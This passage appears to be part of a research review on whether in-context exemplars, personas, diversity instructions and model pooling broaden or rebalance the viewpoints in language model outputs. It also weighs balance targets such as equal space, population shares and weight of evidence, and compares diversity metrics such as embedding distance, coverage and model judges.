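Results on small models conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight exemplars with reversed labels, and not one of thousands of predictions correctly followed the reversal. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, all the models learned altered labels to some extent, including two with about 1.3 billion parameters or fewer. The second study measured improvement over using no exemplars, which is a much easier standard. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models given only exemplars also had difficulty with reversed answers on a task about following directions,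 and fine-tuning worked much better.

A longer prompt can hold far more evidence against the model's prior. Agarwal and colleagues argued this in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), which included a test with reversed sentiment labels for financial news. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeated that test and found that the model needed substantially more exemplars to reverse its labels than to take on a persona. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a wider range of views, because arguing for a less common position is more like taking on a persona than like reversing labels.

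The most detailed recent evidence comes from images. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models edited pictures that contradicted what they had learned, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs were visible, the models often answered two. The researchers then added as many as 32 exemplars to the prompt, balanced by answer and, where possible, split between ordinary and edited pictures. They tested counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations.

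Sixteen exemplars raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on edited pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the exemplars had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on edited pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Models with 4 or 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less specific to edited pictures. In the counting task, however, the exemplars made the 235-billion-parameter model 6.3 points less accurate on ordinary animals.

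In two model families, the exemplars shifted attention from parts of the image that suggested the usual answer, such as those identifying the peacock, to parts that showed the right one, such as its legs. But exemplars could not reliably supply a missing skill. When the models had to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, 16 exemplars improved their counting for some numbers and worsened it for others.

These results conflict less with those of Sorensen and colleagues than they first appear to. The peacock picture has one right answer, and the model can usually count to three, so the exemplars only have to bring out a skill that the prior was suppressing. The model can probably also write a humanitarian argument about immigration already, so exemplars only have to bring that out too. Producing humanitarian arguments in 15% of essays and legal ones in 25% is much harder, because the model has to keep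 several answers likely at once. Exemplars are therefore more likely to make a post-trained model use a neglected view than to make it use several views in the right proportions.

### Evidence on the newest models

None of these studies measures how far exemplars widen or rebalance the views of a current frontier model, and no such test seems to exist elsewhere. Kennedy and colleagues gave politically balanced exemplars to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other commercial models, but had no comparison condition without exemplars. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 only on estimating opinion distributions, which it did more accurately than any of the open models. They also note that outside researchers can't measure what post-training changed in frontier models, because developers don't release the versions from before post-training.

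Newer models still have trouble reproducing the spread of opinion. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the profiles of 340 Americans, without exemplars, and asked how each person had answered questions about vaccines. Of the 340, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini predicted this answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%.

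But the models didn't all err in the same way. GPT-5.4-mini's answers on vaccine safety had only about a quarter of the real variance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 1.64 times the real variance because it greatly overestimated how many people would disagree. Exemplars that widened the first model's answers might therefore push the second even further from real opinion. For one of the two questions, more formal prompts made Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers agree more closely with those of individuals but made the overall distribution less accurate. A test of exemplars on these models would need to measure both individual agreement and the accuracy of the distribution.

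## How exemplars compare with instructions, personas and other prompting methods

Exemplars take time to write, label and balance, so they are only worth using if they do something a simpler prompt doesn't. Studies that compared the two on the same task had mixed results. Adding three exemplars to a description nearly doubled the number of distinct answers Sorensen and colleagues got from instruction-tuned models, and criteria-based prompting gained more from an exemplar than free-form prompting did. But Ghosh and colleagues got more varied opinions from GPT-4o by rewording the request than by adding an exemplar, and in Raj and colleagues' test of hurtful sentences, the instruction alone produced the entire reduction in harm.

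Most research on the alternatives leaves exemplars out. It is still useful, because it shows how much a user can get without them.

### Asking for variety

Telling models to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect in Yao's experiment, but the wording of the request matters. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for eight-sentence stories, short slogans and unusual uses for objects. In one version of the prompt, they told the model to make its answer "stand out from other responses that might be generated". This raised the average cosine distance between answers by 0.04 to 0.06 and improved automated quality scores, while using only about 10% more tokens.

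Instructions may also become more effective as models improve. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) treats variety as a result of following instructions rather than of randomness. Its method raised diversity by up to 2.4 times at similar or higher quality, and more capable models achieved greater diversity with it. The gains persisted even when the model always chose the most likely token. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, had a model explore ideas freely before applying the requirements for a Python exercise. This produced about 1.6 times as many distinct, useful exercises as their baselines.

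The newspaper debates are a harder test because the subjects are contested. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays with varied arguments and structure, the essays split more evenly between the sides, but about half of the human arguments were still missing. More varied sets didn't cover many more of the human arguments. Within a debate, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique, compared with 45% of GPT's, but the two models' coverage differed by at most about five percentage points.

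One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. By default, all five models recommended maintaining basic hygiene but no longer striving for sterility. When asked for variety, four of them also argued for better handwashing, but only one made the point, raised by a human writer, that standards of hygiene depend on culture. On two-sided questions, the models still took a strong stance less often than people did, in 66.4% of essays written with that request compared with 76.1% of human essays.

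In a third prompt, Kim and colleagues gave the model one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. They then compared the supporting arguments in 16 debates where human and model essays had the same main argument.

| Source of the essays | Unique supporting arguments (%) |
|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0 |
| Models, question only | 9.1 |
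| Models, request for variety | 22.9 |
| Models, a human writer's position | 18.4 |

Even when told which position to defend, the models gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. People tended to cite a particular case or remedy, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, while the models relied on general principles and unnamed research.

None of the three prompts included a complete human essay. Such an exemplar could show the model what a specific reason looks like, though the model might copy it. It might have a clearer advantage in conveying form. About 89% of paragraphs in both the varied and the position-guided essays were argument, compared with 71.5% in the human essays, which contained more explanation. An instruction to vary the structure did not close that gap.

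### Human examples in training instead of the prompt

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared maths problems and feedback on school essays from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four open models with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers. About 49% of the human problems required the student to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems.

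The researchers tried to increase variety with two prompts that each requested 20 answers at once. One asked for an estimated probability with each answer, and the other asked for answers that represented diverse instructional values. The share of computation problems fell to 64%, but problems that asked students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained rare. Much of the new variety was superficial, such as different numbers. On the embedding measure, Gemini's problems became as varied as the human ones (an average similarity of 0.342 against 0.347), so a user who relied on that measure alone would have thought the lack of variety was fixed.

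Tan and colleagues used human examples only for training. They fine-tuned two small models on the problems from half of the curriculum units and the comments from half of the writing assignments. In another version, they trained the models to prefer human answers to generated ones. Problems that asked students to compute or construct something still made up 96% of the output. Quality also fell. After preference training, only 76% of one model's problems were solvable, and after fine-tuning on teachers' comments, about a quarter of both models' comments failed the checks for accuracy or relevance. The fine-tuned models wrote questions, as teachers do, but relied on stock ones such as "Why is this relevant?"

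This counts somewhat against exemplars, since training uses far more examples than most prompts. But the human problems were skewed toward computation, and Tan and colleagues did not balance them by type. A frontier model with one exemplar of each type in its prompt might do much better.

### Personas

A persona prompt has the model answer as a particular person. Changing the person with each call gives every answer a different starting point, much as drawing new exemplars would. But a persona usually takes a sentence or less and contains no finished answer for the model to copy.

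Deng and colleagues tested this in their study of fitness products. In each condition, they ran 99 sessions that produced ten ideas each, and counted how many of the 810 possible combinations of categories the ideas covered. The creative personas were well-known fitness entrepreneurs. They drew the ordinary ones at random from a public collection of 200,000 synthetic descriptions, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

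| Source of the ideas | Combinations covered | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 0.88 |

Ordinary personas raised the diversity of GPT-4o's ideas across sessions to the human range, but made each session more repetitive because the same persona stayed in the prompt for all ten ideas. Having the model draft and revise short titles first reduced this repetition. With both methods, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for the same number of people. Part of that gain probably came from writing all ten ideas at once, since the improvement was smaller when the model wrote them one by one.

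Newer models may need such help more. In groups of ten sessions without personas, the first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. The study does not establish how this variety relates to how useful the ideas are.

Personas did less to widen the range of opinions in book reviews. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) split 1,000 human reviews of each book into sentences and grouped similar sentences into "aspects", the points that reviewers raise. It then grouped the reviews into five perspectives by their mix of aspects. Five models reviewed 100 books with a plain prompt, the same prompt at a temperature of 1.5, or a different persona for each review. None of the prompts included an example review. The table gives the percentage of human aspects and perspectives that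 appeared at least once in the models' reviews.

| Model | Aspects: plain | High temperature | Personas | Perspectives: plain | High temperature | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 51.9 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 76.1 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
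| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 44.4 |

Majer and colleagues write that personas covered more aspects than a higher temperature on every model, but their figures show that the higher temperature covered more on both OLMo models. Personas clearly worked better on the other three. Gemini's reviews still represented only a third of the perspectives. They raised nearly every point that people had raised, but most of the reviews combined these points in similar ways. A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives.

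The effect on skew was just as uneven. Personas lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average rating from 4.07 stars to 3.48, close to the human 3.52. The sentiment of its review text, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell only from 0.92 to 0.66, so its reviews were still far more positive than human ones, which averaged 0.03.

### Personas and social bias

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested whether a kinder or more honest persona would make a model fairer. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone high or low in one of six personality traits, then ran three tests of bias.

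On BBQ's unanswerable questions, no persona consistently reduced bias, and several increased it. Llama's average score rose to 54.5 out of 100 when it played someone low in honesty and humility. The category scores that Feng and colleagues quote are all multiples of about 3.3, which suggests roughly 30 questions per category, so small differences between scores are weak evidence.

In the second test, the models continued sentences about different demographic groups. Personas often changed the tone for all groups together, but in most of the 144 comparisons the gap between groups did not change reliably. Feng and colleagues speak of redistribution because a persona can narrow one gap while another persona widens a different one. In GPT-4o-mini, an agreeable persona narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, while a persona high in openness widened the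 gap between religious groups by 0.09. The third test measured word associations, which started close to the maximum stereotype level and barely changed.

These findings are compatible with the success of personas in the product study. Deng and colleagues combined the output of many different personas, which widened the range, whereas Feng and colleagues gave the model one persona at a time and tested whether this corrected a skew. Feng and colleagues also note that longer descriptions or exemplars might shift bias where their short trait descriptions did not.

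Personas require little preparation if a user draws them at random from a public collection. More elaborate methods choose them for variety. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) selects or generates personas that differ widely in meaning, and reports that this can improve creativity on three benchmarks. The evolved generator in *Persona Generators* (2026) produced more varied text than its baselines on conflict resolution and comedy writing. The same selection methods could in principle choose varied exemplars.

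### Random words and text inserted into the answer

A random word is the easiest addition to a prompt, since it takes only a token or two and software can supply it. Agrawal and Goyal found that ten random words worked no better than one, and that a random sentence worked about as well as a word. They saw no irrelevant answers but did not measure quality. Their results for meaningless strings of letters suggested that the added text need not mean anything. This is doubtful, because all four figures are identical to those for random words, so one set may be a copying error. Random context is also unreliable on other tasks. Unrelated facts widened the range of uses suggested for a fork, but randomly chosen facts did not.

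In the supplementary appendix to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues insert short phrases and "diverting tokens" into the answer itself, so the model has to continue from text it didn't generate. On 500 prompts, this raised GPT-5.1's diversity score from 0.27 to 0.70. On essay questions from a graduate admissions test, the part of the data closest to contested opinion, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.52. Nearly all the answers stayed relevant, although the automated judge gave partly relevant answers full credit. The method is harder to use than a prompt because it needs access that lets the user supply part of the answer, and it adds a separate step to correct the grammar.

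The same appendix compares simpler methods on brainstorming topics. Adding "Think outside the box" raised one model's diversity score only from 0.64 to 0.67. Using a different phrase of this kind for each call raised it to 0.81, but relevance fell from 99.7% to 86.5%. Keeping the model's earlier ideas in the prompt and asking for five more raised diversity to 0.91 and kept relevance at 98.1%. However, this makes the prompt longer with each call. If all 50 lists reached the 150-token limit, the model would process about 184,000 tokens of earlier ideas to write 7,500.

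### Planned directions for parallel calls

Keeping a history also forces the calls to run one after another. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a method that avoids this. The model first proposes five broad directions for the task, and the user divides 150 calls equally among them. The calls don't see one another's output, so they can all run at the same time.

The main alternative was to generate 150 answers and then rewrite each one. The prompt for each rewrite included the original answer and two others, with an instruction to differ from all three. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, compared with a plain request.

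| Method | Increase in average distance | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stand out | 0.04 | 1.1 times |
| Planned directions and the instruction | 0.17 | 1.6 times |
| Three earlier answers to avoid | 0.17 | 3.7 times |

Planned directions performed as well as the earlier answers while using less than half the tokens, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 they performed better (0.25 against 0.21). Automated quality scores improved under both methods. The tasks were creative, so the results may not apply to political opinions.

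The study also offers rare evidence on whether context should change between calls. When every call included the same three earlier answers, it took an average of 23.6 randomly sampled responses to match the spread of 150 responses to plain prompts. It took about seven when each call included different earlier answers. This supports redrawing exemplars between calls, although the earlier answers were examples to avoid rather than to follow.

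For topic frames, the equivalent of planned directions is to name a frame in each request, so the user would not need a labelled pool of texts. If the model listed the frames itself, it might leave out the same ones that its essays leave out. The user could add a missing frame with an exemplar from a human source or with a sentence that names the frame.

How many more tokens exemplars use than an instruction depends mainly on their length. Suppose a user wants 100 essays of 400 tokens each, and each request takes 50 tokens, for a total of 45,000. Including four full-length exemplars of 450 tokens each, counting their requests, in every call would raise the total to 225,000, five times as many. Four exemplars of 40 tokens each would raise it to 61,000, about 1.4 times as many. Providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so the difference in price would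 be smaller. Naming a frame instead would add only a few tokens per call and save the hours of labelling.

### Pooling several models

Combining answers from different developers' models requires no exemplars and hardly any preparation, but it works poorly with plain prompts. In *Growing a Tail* (2024), Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, to name three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting, repeating each question ten times per model. When asked for influential people, six of the models gave 180 names in total, but these included only ten different people. Ten respondents on the social network X gave 28 names, which included 25 different people.

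A higher temperature and a request for diverse perspectives raised the six models' total to 37 without substantially increasing errors. This exceeds the human count only because the models' pool contained over six times as many answers. The pool's entropy, which also reflects how evenly the answers are spread, was 4.2 bits, compared with 4.6 for the people. These models are now old, but the finding that pooling needs varied prompts is consistent with the newspaper debates, where five current models mostly gave the same main arguments by default.

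When Kim and colleagues pooled the varied essays from all five models, coverage of the human arguments rose from about half to 73.9%. The pool contained 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. It had five times as many essays as a single model's set, so some of the gain may have come from its size. A fairer test would compare the pool with an equally large set from one model.

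## What should count as balanced, and how to measure it

Those pooled essays were judged on how well they covered the arguments that people make, which is only one possible goal. A user might instead want equal space for every frame, the mix of views found in a population, every reasonable view in one answer, one particular view on request, or space for each view in proportion to the evidence for it. Exemplars that help a model meet one of these goals can make it worse at another.

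*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three of these goals as kinds of pluralism. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully reflects a perspective that the user specifies. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

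### Equal space or population shares

Equal space requires no data about who believes what, and it gives an unfamiliar argument the same chance as a popular one. Its main weakness is that the result depends on how someone divides up the views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a perspective can gain influence merely because someone has divided it in two. With four frames, security gets 25% of the space. If the user splits security into crime and border defence, the two together get 40%.

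Population shares avoid this problem, because splitting a frame also splits its share. They are the natural target for simulating a survey or trying out its questions. But as Sorensen and colleagues note, a model that matches a population repeats common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. It is also unclear which population a general chatbot should match, and for many open-ended questions there are no data on how often people give each answer. Finally, the range of views appears only across multiple answers, so someone who reads just one may gain little.

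A model can closely match the views of a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall share of 50% exactly right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

### Every reasonable view or the requested one

An answer that gives every reasonable view saves the reader from asking repeatedly and encourages them to weigh the options, but deciding which views are reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues include answers that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that a significant part of the population would accept. Neither test has a threshold, so two careful users could build different exemplar sets from the same definition.

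Covering many views is also different from sounding neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models that covered more legitimate viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral (a moderate negative correlation). A user who picks the blandest texts as exemplars may therefore reduce coverage.

The argument for giving users the view they request is that they often know what they need, such as practice for a debate or advice that respects their values. But someone still has to decide which views a model should refuse to adopt, and asking for the view of a broad group invites stereotypes. A user who only asks for their own side will also see a narrow range of views, even if the model follows each request faithfully.

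Even a large change in the output may not bring it closer to the requested view. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and 50% of the model's answers support it by default. If exemplars from that group raise the model's figure to 90%, its error grows from 10 points to 30. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing both the steered and unsteered answers with real answers from the group.

### When the evidence is one-sided

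Equal space misleads readers when nearly all the evidence supports one side. *A dangerous balancing act* observes that this false balance is a bias that usually comes from trying to avoid bias. In three experiments described in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), the psychologists Megan Imundo and David Rapp presented two positions on climate change as equally valid, although scientists agreed with only one. This lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus. Emphasising the consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers.

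Giving the better-supported side more space may not be enough. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes three experiments in which 887 people saw a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three advocates of the scientific position and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier. There was no evidence across the experiments that the five-to-one panel reduced the damage from the denier's claims, even when every guest spoke. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand did reduce the damage, at least among university students.

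An essay with five paragraphs for one side and one for the other may not convey how strong the evidence is. An exemplar could show the model how to state that strength directly. Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest giving the support or certainty for each answer along with its content, though they add that models struggled to do this in 2024.

Weighting by evidence has limits too. Evidence can show how immigration affects wages, but it can't settle what a country owes to refugees. Someone must also judge the evidence, and a view with little support today may turn out to be right. Weighting by evidence therefore suits factual claims better than frames. An essay can give four frames equal space and still state each fact only as confidently as the evidence allows.

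Models may not need much correction for false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested them on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they did not shift towards it when users expressed scepticism. An exemplar set with one text for each side could introduce false balance to a model that didn't have it.

### The same exemplars under different targets

Wu and Bodhwani ask whether a city should expand car-free streets and assign hypothetical shares to three positions. In the table, these shares represent the views of the city's residents, alongside invented results for a model with and without balanced exemplars. All figures are percentages.

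| Position | No exemplars | Balanced exemplars | Equal split | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 55 | 40 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Expand with exemptions | 30 | 32 | 33.3 | 30 |
| Keep current access | 15 | 28 | 33.3 | 20 |

With the exemplars, the mix of answers is closer to an equal split (total variation distance falls from 0.22 to 0.07) but further from residents' views (the distance rises from 0.05 to 0.10). If each answer defends a single position, the exemplars don't help a reader who wants all three positions in one answer. A reader who wants the case for keeping current access gets it 28% of the time instead of 15%, but would probably get it far more often by asking for it.

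The conflict is sharper on a factual question. Suppose 99 of 100 experts agree and the model gives their view in 98% of its answers. If balanced exemplars lower this to 60%, the distance from an equal split falls from 0.48 to 0.10, while the distance from expert opinion rises from 0.01 to 0.39.

A lower distance doesn't rule out a missing view either. The invented Model B was closer than Model A to both of the earlier targets but never used the humanitarian frame, so missing views need a separate check.

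### Embedding distance and distinct reasons

Much of the research on exemplars measures diversity by the average distance between embeddings. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures, including this one, in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separated diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the texts fall across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built series of five datasets in which only that component increased, and checked whether the measures ranked the datasets correctly.

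Average distance did well on simulated data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its correlation with the correct ranking fell to roughly half, and the researchers advise against using it. Graph entropy, which they calculate from a network of the embeddings, did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88 on the Wikipedia sentences. Average distance also measured balance poorly with one embedding model and well with another. Each dataset contained 10,000 items, so these results may not apply to a list of ten opinions.

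An embedding represents a whole text as a single point, and changes in tone, names or phrasing can move it. Suppose, as a simplification, that reasons account for 60% of the similarity between two opinions and wording for 40%. Ten opinions that give the same reason in completely different words are 0.40 apart on average. Ten opinions with identical phrasing, split evenly between two unrelated reasons, are only 0.33 apart on average, because 20 of the 45 pairs share a reason and have a distance of zero. The list with one reason therefore scores as more diverse than the list with two.

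*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) tried an average of this kind on opinions from different roles, but abandoned it because it reacted to word choice and didn't fully capture differences in meaning. Measuring word overlap directly is no better. *PLDiv* (2026) cites human evaluations in which such scores captured variation in form better than variation in meaning. Models readily copy the form of exemplars, so four exemplars in distinctive styles could raise the score without adding any new reasons to the output.

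Counting distinct reasons comes closer to what most users want, but someone has to decide when two reasons are the same, and a model can raise the count by adding weak ones. Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that also appear in a human reference set. If the set contains ten reasons and the model gives eight, five of which match, coverage is 50% and validity is 62.5%. Adding twelve more reasons with one new match would raise coverage to 60% but cut validity to 30%. Validity can be too strict because it also falls when the model gives a good argument that nobody in the human sample made.

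### Plausible answers near the centre

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compare answers without sorting them into reasons first. They embed human and model answers to the same task and count two answers as a match if they lie within a set radius of each other. The radius is the median distance from a human answer to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. They then calculate two figures:

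coverage = human answers that match a model answer / all human answers

in-boundary rate = model answers that match a human answer / all model answers

Coverage measures breadth as the share of human answers that match a model answer. The in-boundary rate measures plausibility as the share of model answers that match a human one. In the paper's example, people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, to lasso cows and steer, to make a swing, or as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Three of the four human answers have a match, so coverage is 75%. Two of the three model answers have one, so the in-boundary rate is 67%. The two lasso answers count separately, so a model gets more credit for a common idea than it would if only distinct ideas were counted.

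The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and short Harry Potter fan fiction. The benchmark was a second human sample, the same size as each model's sample. The table gives average percentages.

| Task | In-boundary rate, models | In-boundary rate, people | Coverage, models | Coverage, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
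| Uses for a rope | 94.4 | 90.0 | 35.2 | 88.9 |
| Unrelated words | 97.7 | 93.0 | 38.6 | 89.4 |
| Fan fiction | 96.6 | 89.9 | 46.7 | 88.5 |

The models stayed within the human range more consistently than people did, but covered at most about half as much of it. A very high in-boundary rate can therefore indicate narrowness. At a temperature of 0.3, 99.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's uses for a rope were within the human range, but they covered only 9.5% of the human answers. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the models' average coverage on this task from 21% to 50% and lowered the in-boundary rate from 97% to 92%.

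The models mostly reached human answers that resembled many others. For rope uses, the best configuration achieved 70% of the human benchmark's coverage overall, but only 41% among the most unusual 30% of human answers. The figures were 75% and 24% for word lists, and 62% and 41% for fan fiction. About 89% of the human stories that Qwen2.5-7B reached named a character from the books, compared with 60% of those it missed. "Unusual" here describes an answer's position among the embeddings, not necessarily how few people hold a view.

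The method seems more reliable for short answers than for long ones. Human and model raters judged 77% of the matched rope uses clearly similar in use or function, compared with 23% of the unmatched ones. For story events, the figures were 32% and 11%. The human stories also came from a fan fiction site and weren't written in response to the models' prompt, which may explain some of the gap in coverage.

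Average embedding distance was an imperfect guide to coverage. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, its correlation with coverage relative to people ranged from 0.35 to 0.89, depending on the task and the embedding model. The prompts contained no exemplars. Running the test with and without them, with the same number of answers each time, would show whether exemplars help a model produce the unusual answers that people give or only spread its answers around the centre.

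### Judgement by people and models

The most direct check is to ask people whether two answers differ in a way that matters. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had 11 people label 105 pairs of GPT-4o's responses as the same or meaningfully different, and compared the majority's labels with several automatic measures. These included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet as judges, which were told what counts as a difference in each kind of task.

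| Measure | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, advice and opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Model judges | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 |

This is good evidence for using model judges, but each kind of task had only 15 pairs. On creative writing, embedding distance scored 0.79 and the three judges scored between 0.67 and 0.87, so the judges had no clear advantage. Recognising that two opinions differ is also easier than naming the frame of each, and GPT-4o did poorly at naming frames in earlier tests. Judges should check for refusals too, because a prompt can appear to remove bias by stopping the model from answering.

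A sensible test of exemplars would combine measures. Coverage of distinct reasons could show the range of views, total variation distance could show the skew, and human readers could check both against a sample of outputs.

### When answers ought to be the same

All these measures are appropriate only when variety is desirable, which depends on the task. Jain and colleagues divide requests into eight categories and specify what should differ between good answers in each.

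| Task | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The correct answer chosen |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
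| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as plot or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view |

Five responses were requested for each prompt. For questions with one correct answer, general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. Instructions written for the task kept the commercial models to a single answer. For maths problems, general instructions failed to produce different methods, while instructions to use different strategies produced two or three.

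The study used instructions, not exemplars, but exemplars meant to add variety would probably do similar harm. They could make a model give different answers to a question with only one correct answer, or change the result of a calculation when only the method should vary. On encyclopedia questions, they could lead it to invent facts or misrepresent history. When a model simulates a die roll, example rolls might bias it towards the numbers they contain. Exemplars for variety are much better suited to design, creative writing, advice and opinions.

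An application that adds such exemplars automatically would first need to identify the category of task. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, commercial models chose the right category about 85% of the time and open models about 50%. Many requests also belong to more than one category. An essay on immigration, for example, might report last year's asylum applications and then argue about what the country should do. Exemplars for such an essay should keep the facts fixed while the arguments change. Every text about the runway could cite the same number of airport jobs, for instance, and draw a different conclusion.
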